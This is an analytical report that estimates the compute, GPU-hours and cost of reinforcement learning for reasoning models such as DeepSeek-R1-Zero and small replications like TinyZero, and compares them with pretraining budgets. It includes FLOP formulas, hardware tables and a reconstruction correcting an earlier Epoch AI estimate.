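# The compute cost of reinforcement learning for reasoning, compared with AI training budgets of 2020 to 2023

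## The two training stages and how their costs are measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and published its method. Both companies began with an ordinary language model and added a second stage of training, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. Large language models had existed since at least GPT-3 in 2020, which raises the question of whether somebody could have paid for this second stage several years earlier. The answer depends on how much computation the stage takes and what counts as its cost.

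### What each stage does

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random values. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call pretraining the most compute-intensive stage of building a language model. The training objective weights every token equally, whatever its quality. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text plausibly, but nothing in its training favours a correct solution over a merely typical one.

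Reasoning RL (RL stands for reinforcement learning) trains the base model further on its own attempts. Nobody has to write out model solutions, since the data set needs only problems and a way of checking the answers. Most open projects use some variant of an algorithm from DeepSeek, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. One turn of its loop runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of problems. For R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 32 problems per step.
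2. Sample several responses to each problem. A response is one complete solution, working and answer together; the literature also calls it a rollout. The model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the responses differ. DeepSeek took 16 per problem, or 512 per step.
3. Check the answers. A program compares the final number with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and assigns a reward.
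4. Score each response against the others in its group, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Then adjust the parameters so that the tokens of above-average responses become more probable and those of below-average responses less so.

The updated model then generates new responses to new problems. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the update strongly favours the few correct responses. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, although the developer has still paid for the compute to generate it.

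Because of this last detail, the compute needed for the second stage depends on the quality of the first. With 16 independent attempts, a model that solves a given problem 10% of the time produces a mix of correct and incorrect answers, and so a usable signal, about 81% of the time. At a 1% success rate the share falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. These figures are calculated from the binomial formula. A weak base model therefore greatly increases the compute that reasoning RL needs, and a weak enough one makes it unworkable, even if each response takes very little compute.

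### Counting the operations

The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from the token requires a backward pass as well, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about 4 more. This gives the standard estimate for pretraining:

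**Pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Most older models use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so its active parameters are a small part of the total.

In reasoning RL the model must first produce the text that it will learn from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, charge 2 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and the usual 6 for learning from it:

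**Reasoning RL FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens**

Extra models and repeated calculations raise the multiplier. Many GRPO runs keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalise the model in training for drifting too far from it. Running each response through the reference model adds 2, for a total of 10. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also arrives at 10, without a reference model, because its training code computes the probability of each generated token a second time before the update. A run that does both has a multiplier of 12. The older algorithm PPO also trains a value model, which predicts how well a half-finished response will turn out. If the value model is as large as the main one, training it adds roughly another 6.

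Discarding responses before the learning step lowers the figure. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a run that discards every group whose responses all earned the same reward, so the model learns from only a small part of what it generated. Generation then accounts for 89% of all FLOP, and the total is little more than 2 FLOP per parameter per generated token. Long responses raise the figure, because the formula leaves out attention, the computation that relates each new token to all earlier ones. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts generation at 4 instead of 2 for DeepSeek's base model at lengths of about 4,000 tokens. Its total is still 8, because it counts only the backward pass as learning. A multiplier of 8 is therefore a reasonable default, but a particular run might be at 2 or at 12.

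*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied GRPO to a model of 3.09 billion parameters in a small run of 300 steps. The aim was safer behaviour rather than better mathematics, but the compute is calculated the same way. The model generated 19,200 responses averaging about 745 tokens, or 14.3 million tokens in total. With a reference model, the formula gives 10 × 3.09 billion × 14.3 million, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on a hypothetical, modest corpus of one trillion tokens would take 6 × 3.09 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 42,000 times as much compute, because the corpus has 70,000 times as many tokens but pretraining uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 10.

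### From operations to hours and dollars

Nobody rents FLOP. Developers rent chips by the hour, and a GPU-hour (a chip-hour, for Google's TPUs) costs the same whether the chip is calculating or waiting. The link between the two is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a run turns into useful work:

**GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)**

Multiplying by the hourly price gives the cost in dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, uses this formula with prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. It assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL.

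RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to generate text one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. To generate each new token, the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory, at two bytes each in 16-bit precision, and it performs only two operations with each parameter. That is one operation per byte, but a chip such as Nvidia's H800 can perform nearly 300 in the time it takes to fetch a byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of generation, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

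The remedy is to generate many responses at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. *BroRL* (2025) raised the number of samples from 16 to 512 and nearly doubled throughput on the same hardware, from 36.5 to 72.4 samples a second. But memory limits how many responses can be generated at once, because each unfinished response needs its own memory, and needs more as it grows. Mixture-of-experts models also benefit less, because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens, perhaps an eighth to a thirty-second according to one commenter in the LessWrong thread *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*. Responses also end at different times. In the systems that *History Rhymes* (2025) monitored, the first chip to finish its share sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase while the longest responses were completed.

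Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic by the formula above, but it takes a much larger share of the time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect earlier results in which generation took from about 70% to over 90% of each training step, and found 49–58% in their own tests with shorter responses. *History Rhymes* reports more than 95% where responses could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

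These shares allow a rough check on Denain and Wu's range of 5–20%. Suppose the same chips alternate between generating and learning, and that learning runs at 30% utilisation. The whole loop then averages 20% if generation takes half the time, 6% if it takes 85%, and 2% if it takes 95%. So 5–20% looks right for responses of moderate length but too high for very long ones. Denain and Wu seem unsure of the range themselves, since their appendix gives 1–10% for RL while their main text gives 5–20%. Epoch AI, however, had earlier judged a figure of around 5% unrealistically low for DeepSeek's run, based on the speed and prices at which DeepSeek was serving its models to customers.

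Direct measurements of large runs are scarce. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained a model with 235 billion total parameters on coding tasks, using 64 chips for learning and 192 for generating. The 64 learning chips reached 10.5% utilisation and spent 30% of the time waiting for responses. The run also discarded 60% of the responses it started. It used an agent task and open-source software, and a laboratory with better-tuned systems may well do better.

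Comparing runs from different years also requires accounting for changes in the chips. The peak speeds below are the nominal figures that Nvidia and Google publish, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Chip | Launch | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Equivalent of 1,000 H800-hours, by speed | The same, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 7,900 hours | 3,700 hours |
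| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 3,200 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1.2 | 3,600 hours | 2,800 hours |
| Nvidia H800 (SXM version) | 2023 | 989 | 3.35 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Hours on one chip can be converted into hours on another by multiplying by the ratio of their peak speeds and correcting for any difference in utilisation. This conversion is right for pretraining, but it probably overstates how much slower older chips are at reasoning RL. Much of the running time in reasoning RL depends on memory bandwidth, which has grown more slowly than peak speed. A V100 has an eighth of the H800's arithmetic speed but more than a quarter of its bandwidth. Neither column accounts for memory capacity. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes against the H800's 80, so a large model has to be split across more V100s, and communication between them takes extra time.

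The same training runs can rank differently when measured in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. For example, a pretraining run of 10²¹ FLOP at 25% utilisation on H800s takes about 1,120 GPU-hours, while an RL run of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 10% utilisation on the same chips takes about 1,690, despite doing less arithmetic. On A100s, the pretraining run would take about 3,560 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the RL run on H800s, but it would cost less than the RL run if an A100 rented for less than 47% of the hourly price of an H800.

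The same uncertainty affects estimates of FLOP from GPU hours. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100s, the unrestricted version of the H800, for the RL stage of its model Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* converted these hours into 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation. At Denain and Wu's 5–20%, the total would be between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Where a developer has disclosed GPU hours, they are more certain than the FLOP estimates derived from them.

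### Three costs behind one question

The question of whether a model was affordable to train can refer to any of three sums. The smallest is the final-run cost, which is the compute used in the training run that produced the released model. DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 is a final-run cost, and both formulas above give only this cost.

The programme cost adds the experiments, failed attempts and preparation that led up to the final run. It is usually much larger than the cost of the final run alone, and much harder to find out. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies they examined. The final run may be nearly the whole cost for a team that copies a published recipe, but a team in 2021 had no recipe for reasoning RL to copy.

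Whether to count the cost of the base model depends on whether the developer already has one. OpenAI had GPT-3 in 2020, so trying reasoning RL would have added only the cost of the RL, while a newcomer would have had to pay for pretraining first. But RL also requires a base model strong enough to learn from its own attempts. Epoch AI calls a good, cheap and fast base model "most of the difficulty" in R1's success. In experiments with small chess-playing models, Shen and colleagues could predict performance after RL largely from how well pretraining had gone. If the same holds for mathematics and code, as their one test on a mathematical language model suggests, a laboratory in 2020 could have had ample money for RL but no base model good enough to justify spending it.

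## DeepSeek-R1: 147,000 GPU-hours on top of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model it had released in December 2024. The paper released with R1 a month later described the RL method but omitted the training cost and several settings that outsiders would have needed to calculate it. DeepSeek supplied the cost and the missing settings in September 2025, in a revised version that *Nature* published after peer review. According to CTV News, this was the company's first public estimate of R1's training cost.

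### The disclosed cost

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. It produced R1-Zero by applying RL to V3's base model without first showing it any worked solutions. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's responses, rewritten to be readable, and then applied RL. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added some 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. Finally, it fine-tuned the original base model on all of this data and ran another round of RL.

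The GPU-hours and dollar amounts below are DeepSeek's own, from *DeepSeek-R1*. The last column is a calculation from V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Relative to V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5% |

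DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours match its chip count and training times. It used 512 H800s (written as "64*8") for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and roughly 80 hours on R1, which comes to 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours. Some press reports have the wrong number of chips. HyperAI's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* lists 648, evidently because the asterisk was dropped. With 648 chips, R1-Zero would have taken about 128,000 GPU-hours, which contradicts DeepSeek's table.

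The dollar amounts are based on an assumed rental price, not on what DeepSeek paid. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu used for Epoch AI, the total would be between $221,000 and $441,000. This covers only the final run and excludes earlier trials on a smaller model. Outsiders cannot audit the hours, but the number is ordinary for such a run. It is close to Nvidia's 140,000 hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 H800-hours, or $0.53 million, for the RL stage of MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 46 billion active parameters.

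V3 itself cost far more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pretraining at $5.328 million, again at $2 per GPU-hour. Extending the model to long texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours. Pretraining took almost two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which could in principle have supplied all of R1's GPU-hours in three days.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of making R1 at $300,000, which is true only for a company that already has V3. A company starting from nothing would have needed about $5.9 million for the final runs alone. R1 still took about 30 times as many GPU-hours as the fine-tuning and RL that had turned the V3 base model into a chatbot, which took only 5,000.

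### The arithmetic behind the hours

Calculating how much arithmetic the chips did in those hours starts with the training settings. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 responses per problem, for a total of 5.32 million responses.

The total is 5.32 million responses because DeepSeek defines a step as a single update of the model and gives the batch size for one step as 512. It generated responses in rounds of 8,192, split each round at random into 16 batches and updated the model once on each batch. Counting a whole round as one step would overstate the total at 85 million.

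DeepSeek's report that training covered 1.6 epochs, or 1.6 passes through the set of problems, does not fit well with its other figures. At 32 problems per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 problems, which implies a set of 208,000. The paper's table of RL data lists only about 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic, which would make 4.2 epochs. Perhaps R1-Zero had a larger set than the table describes. Either way, the discrepancy does not support the higher count, since 85 million responses would mean going through the 80,000 problems 67 times.

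The average response length is less certain, because DeepSeek plots it over training but gives no overall mean. From a similar curve in the first version of the paper, Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 tokens over roughly 8,000 steps, with the length reaching about 8,000 tokens by the end. The final run lasted 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the average length jumped. If the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens, the remaining 2,200 would have needed to average about 23,000 to bring the overall mean up to 8,000. If those 2,200 steps averaged 12,000, the overall mean would be about 5,700.

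The samples that DeepSeek later generated to fine-tune R1 suggest a similar length. They average about 6,100 tokens in mathematics, 7,400 in code, 4,900 in science and 2,700 in logic, or about 5,400 when weighted by the number of RL problems in each subject. R1-Zero's responses may have been somewhat longer, since DeepSeek kept only correct and readable solutions for fine-tuning. Even so, a mean of 8,000 tokens is more likely to be too high than too low. It is still a sensible assumption for a comparison with older budgets, where the risk to avoid is understating the compute that RL used.

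The table below applies the formula from the previous section, 8 FLOP per active parameter per generated token, to V3's 37 billion active parameters. For comparison, 512 H800s running at their full 16-bit speed for 198 hours could perform 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Assumed mean length | Generated tokens | FLOP | Utilisation (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.5% |
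| Every response at the limit | 211 billion | 6.3 × 10²² | 17% |

The last row is an upper bound that does not rely on values read from a curve. Even if every response had reached DeepSeek's length limit, the GPUs would have done about a sixth of the computation they were capable of.

The multiplier of 8 is slightly low for this run. It rises to about 12 when we account for the reference model and V3's arithmetic-heavy attention. With a mean of 8,000 tokens, the total would then be 1.9 × 10²² FLOP and utilisation would be about 5%, the bottom of Denain and Wu's main range for RL.

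To improve efficiency, DeepSeek placed extra copies of the busiest experts on its chips so that no single chip held up the others. It also used a component of V3 that predicts several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks together, shortening the wait for the longest responses. Programs checked answers while the chips did other work. But a round of 8,192 responses gives each of 512 chips only 16 to work on, and fewer as the short ones finish. The same chips also switched between generating, scoring and learning, and the software had to move the model out of their memory after each phase.

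Pretraining used the same type of chip far more efficiently than RL did. V3's pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 35% of what the chips could have done in 2.664 million hours at their 16-bit peak. (DeepSeek did much of this arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the nominal peak, so true utilisation was closer to 17%.) R1-Zero's RL reached a tenth of V3's utilisation, measured against the same 16-bit peak. It generated 0.3% as many tokens as V3's pretraining processed and needed 0.4% as many FLOP, but it took 3.8% as many GPU-hours. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, while RL at R1-Zero's rate would have taken about 2.4 million.

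### Checking the count against the clock

The 5.32 million responses came from 650 rounds of 8,192 each. The run lasted 198 hours, so each round took 18 minutes on average. In that time, the chips generated the responses, ran them through the reference model and made 16 updates.

A round can't end until its longest response is finished. Epoch AI puts R1's speed at around 50 tokens per second as DeepSeek served it to customers. At that speed, a response of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, which leaves 7 minutes of the average round for other work. A response at the later limit of 65,536 tokens takes 22 minutes, longer than the average round, but that limit applied only to the last 140 rounds or so. If those took half an hour each, the roughly 510 earlier rounds would still have had 15 minutes each. The lower count therefore fits within the disclosed running time, but with little time left over.

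The 5,000 GPU-hours spent creating the fine-tuning data allow another check. The finished data contain 4.1 billion tokens in about 627,000 reasoning samples. Each GPU must therefore have averaged at least 225 tokens a second, and probably a good deal more, since DeepSeek also generated many responses that it discarded. At 225 tokens a second, generating 43 billion tokens would take 53,000 GPU-hours. That is about half of what R1-Zero used, and the rest would have gone to learning and waiting. The check is rough because bulk sampling is easier than RL, which has to wait for the slowest response, but it does show that DeepSeek's systems were fast enough to generate 43 billion tokens in the time available.

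R1's RL is harder to reconstruct because DeepSeek gives a step count only for the final round (1,700 steps). At R1-Zero's average of 9.7 GPU-hours per step, the 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 would cover about 4,200 steps, leaving about 2,500 for the earlier round. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples adds only around 2,000 GPU-hours, assuming two or three passes at V3's pretraining speed.

### Epoch AI's estimate and what the disclosure does to it

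In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated from the first version of the paper that R1-Zero's RL had taken 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, with about 2 trillion generated tokens and a cost of about $1 million. The disclosed hardware could not have done this much work, which would have required 170% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Even with all arithmetic in 8-bit format, the run would have needed about 85% of the 8-bit peak, roughly five times the share that V3's pretraining achieved. The estimate is also nearly ten times the ceiling in the table above, which is calculated as if every response reaches the length limit.

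The mistake is almost certainly in the number of responses. DeepSeek had not yet published the batch size for R1-Zero, so Epoch AI used the one from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the earlier DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO. There, DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and used a "training batch size" of 1,024. Epoch AI took that batch size to mean 1,024 questions, and therefore 65,536 responses, per step.

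*DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether the 1,024 are questions or responses. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek counts responses, since 32 questions with 16 responses each make "a training batch size of 512". If it counted the same way a year earlier, the 1,024 were 16 questions with 64 responses each. Using 1,024 responses per step in Epoch AI's formula, with its 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per response, gives 33 billion tokens and 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is close to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP reconstructed here from the disclosed settings. The agreement makes responses the more likely reading but does not prove it.

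The running time also rules out the higher count. Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek sampled new responses before every update, as in *DeepSeekMath*. With 10,400 updates in 198 hours, each round would have lasted 69 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, that is enough time for a response of about 3,400 tokens, and many responses were far longer.

| | Epoch AI, January 2025 | R1-Zero | Basis of the R1-Zero figure |
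|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | disclosed |
| Responses per step | 65,536 | 512 | disclosed |
| Responses in all | 524 million | 5.3 million | calculated |
| Mean length | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | assumed |
| Generated tokens | 2.1 trillion | 43 billion | calculated |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | calculated |
| GPU-hours | about 490,000 (implied) | 101,000 | disclosed |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 | disclosed, at $2 an hour |

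Epoch AI's FLOP estimate was about 49 times too high, but its cost estimate was only 5 times too high, because a second error partly offset the wrong token count. Epoch AI assumed that RL would use the chips as efficiently as pretraining had, but each chip did only about a tenth as much arithmetic per hour. It rejected a utilisation of 5% partly because of a price check, but that check used the same 2 trillion tokens, so it could not reveal that the token count was wrong. The reconstructed run's utilisation was 2.3%, measured against the 8-bit peak that Epoch AI used.

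Epoch AI named the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty, but using the alternative it mentioned, 512 questions, would only have halved the result. As of November 2025, two months after the disclosure, its article still gave the original figures. Its broader conclusions have held up. It argued that R1's RL had cost much less than V3's pretraining and that there was no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs, which many people suspected at the time. Its estimate for all of R1's training was also about $1 million, compared with the $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed.

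### What the RL bought

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The answers are whole numbers, so they are easy to check. At the start of RL, the model solved 15.6% of the problems on an average attempt. By the end it solved 77.9%, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. For comparison, DeepSeek reported a score of 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

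The next table splits the gains between R1-Zero and the later training. The V3 column is for the finished chatbot, not the base model, and DeepSeek had already trained that chatbot on some output from an early R1-series model. Comparisons with this column therefore understate how much RL improved the base model.

| Benchmark | V3 chatbot | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
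| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours produced nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and science. The other 46,000 made the model better at programming and more appealing to use. R1-Zero is therefore the relevant run for estimating when a laboratory would first have had enough compute to teach a model to reason, while the full 147,000 GPU-hours of R1 are relevant to when it could have made a product.

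Some of the gain on AIME might come from problems the model had already seen. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with the test questions and used only competition problems from before 2023 for RL, but it concedes that paraphrased questions could have remained. A 2024 Chinese mathematics competition is a cleaner test because it took place after V3's training data cut-off. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for the V3 chatbot, so memorised questions cannot account for most of the improvement.

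The price also reflects how good V3's base model already was. If every training problem had been as hard for it as the average AIME problem was at the start, 16 attempts would have included at least one success and one failure about 93% of the time, so very few groups would have been wasted. The training problems varied in difficulty, but the base model also started well on other material. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to about 90%. DeepSeek did not have this success with RL on smaller base models, so a weaker model might not have improved at any price comparable to the $202,000 spent on improving V3's base model.

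### The R1-Zero-sized stage

To compare R1-Zero with the budgets of earlier years, this report applies a fixed amount of RL to models of different sizes. This amount, called the **R1-Zero-sized stage** from here on, is 5.3 million responses averaging 8,000 tokens, or about 43 billion generated tokens. The number of responses follows from DeepSeek's disclosed settings, while the average length is a generous assumption.

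At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, such a stage takes 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per billion active parameters. For V3, that gives the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP calculated above.

The 101,000 GPU-hours do not scale so simply, because they depend on the H800's speed and on the low utilisation that DeepSeek achieved with a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. An older model that uses all its parameters for every token gains more from generating many responses at once, so it might reach a higher utilisation than R1-Zero's 3.5% if its chips have enough memory.

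## TinyZero and other small replications

Training R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter model that generated responses thousands of tokens long, took 101,000 GPU-hours. The same training loop can run on one rented machine if the model is small and the problems are easy. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and five colleagues showed this in January 2025 with TinyZero. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates their repository to 21 January, the day after DeepSeek released R1.

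### One number puzzle for under $30

TinyZero's main task was Countdown, a puzzle from the British game show of the same name. The player gets a few numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 7, 19, 36 and 55 and the target is 65, one correct answer is 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. A short program determines the reward by evaluating the expression and checking that it uses every number exactly once.

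The team tried several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The README of *TinyZero* reports that the base model with 3 billion parameters (3B) learned to check its own answers and search for better ones, while the 0.5B model "fails to learn reasoning". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the smallest model guessed one solution and stopped, whether or not it was right. Models of 1.5B began to pick up better techniques, and those of 3B to 7B found the answer in fewer steps. Because the smallest model did not check its guesses, training could not reward it for checking them.

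The README gives a cost of under $30 and specifies two GPUs for the 3B model, but not which GPUs or how long they ran. At $2 to $3 an hour, roughly the H100 rental price in Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, $30 buys 10 to 15 GPU-hours. At 5–20% utilisation, that is between 2 × 10¹⁸ and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 1.3 × 10²² estimated for R1-Zero. The $30 covers only the final run, not whatever the team spent getting the script to work.

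Two other replications make the claim credible. *Mini-R1* (2025), a tutorial inspired by Pan's project, ran 450 steps on four H100s in about six hours, or about 24 GPU-hours, which would cost $48 to $72 at the same prices. It started from the version of Qwen2.5-3B that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, and its success rate was about 25% after 100 steps, 40% after 200 and 50% at the end. An earlier attempt with settings from *DeepSeekMath* had become unstable after about 150 steps. A group at McGill University trained the 3B base model on a single GPU in under ten hours and reached about 60%, according to SourcePulse's *nano-aha-moment by McGill-NLP*.

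All three projects reproduced the behaviour of trying a combination, checking it and trying another. The responses printed in *Mini-R1* show how limited this skill is. In one, the model had to make 78 from 16, 39 and 55. It first tried 55 + 39 − 16, which is correct, but miscalculated the result as 68 and rejected it. Two lines later it tried 55 − 16 + 39, the same sum in a different order, and got 78. RL had taught the model a search procedure that could recover from arithmetic errors, but the model still made them.

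Countdown suits this procedure well. Three numbers can form at most 192 different expressions and four numbers at most 7,680, many of them equivalent, so even clumsy guessing succeeds fairly often and the model soon has correct answers to learn from. Few problems in mathematics have so few candidate answers. TinyZero's team also trained on multiplication, where the model learned to split a product into easier parts, but the README gives no score on any general mathematics test. McGill-NLP's *Model Card for nano-aha-moment-3b* warns that the model may do poorly on complex mathematics outside the game.

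### Competition mathematics from a base model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. They trained it on competition problems from the three hardest levels of MATH. The run took 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 A100-hours. With one attempt per problem, the resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (43.3%), up from 5 (16.7%) for the base model with the same prompt format. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 26.5% to 51.4%.

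Oat-Zero-7B improves on TinyZero but remains far below R1-Zero, which solved 77.9% of AIME problems. One reason is that Oat-Zero-7B's base model could handle only about 4,000 tokens, so its responses had to stop at 3,000.

A similar run cost about the same. In the Absolute Zero project the model writes its own training problems and then solves them. According to *reproducing absolute zero*, a post on LessWrong by a team that tried to repeat it, the original paper reported about 60 hours on four A800s for Qwen2.5-7B. (The A800 is the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed.)

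The next table compares these runs. TinyZero's hours are calculated from its price, and the FLOP ranges for the small runs assume 5–20% utilisation. The dollar figures assume $2 to $3 for an H100-hour and $1 to $2 for an A100-hour or A800-hour, except for TinyZero and R1-Zero, whose dollar figures come from their developers.

| Run | Starting model | Chip time | A100-hours, by speed | FLOP | Cost |
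|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | 10–15 H100-hours | 32–48 | 0.2–1.1 × 10¹⁹ | under $30 |
| Mini-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24 H100-hours | 76 | 0.4–1.7 × 10¹⁹ | $48–72 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 216 A100-hours | 216 | 1.2–4.9 × 10¹⁹ | $216–432 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 240 A800-hours | 240 | 1.3–5.4 × 10¹⁹ | $240–480 |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 base | 101,000 H800-hours | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | $202,000 |

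The small runs were cheap partly because the models are small, but mostly because they did so little RL. An RL stage the size of R1-Zero's would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP on a 7B model, roughly fifty times the top of Oat-Zero's range. Giving a 7B model as much RL as DeepSeek gave V3 would therefore cost far more than the few hundred dollars spent on these runs.

DeepSeek may, however, have generated more text than it needed. GRPO, as DeepSeek published it, divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and Liu and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards longer wrong answers. They removed that division and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. In a test on a 1.5B model, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall.

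It is harder to tell whether the flaw increased the compute used to train R1-Zero. On 500 MATH problems, Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's wrong answers were 1.65 times as long as its correct ones, not counting those cut off at the length limit. For the V3 base model before any RL, their figures give a ratio of 1.67. The flaw should have lengthened wrong answers more than correct ones, but RL made both about eight times longer. The 8,000-token average assumed for the R1-Zero-sized stage may therefore include some waste, but this comparison doesn't reveal any.

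### Runs that start from R1's output

Some of the best-known low-cost results started from distilled models rather than plain base models. DeepSeek released six of these alongside R1, each trained to imitate R1's written solutions. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, became a popular starting point for RL on a tight budget. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and that the resulting models outperformed the small models DeepSeek tried training directly with RL.

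*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) applied GRPO to this 1.5B model on four A40s, an older and slower chip, within 24 hours and for about $42. The best of the resulting Open-RS models scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1. A score of 46.7% is 14 problems out of 30, which suggests one attempt at each. Chance can easily move such a score by nine points, so the lead over o1-preview is weak evidence that the Open-RS model is better.

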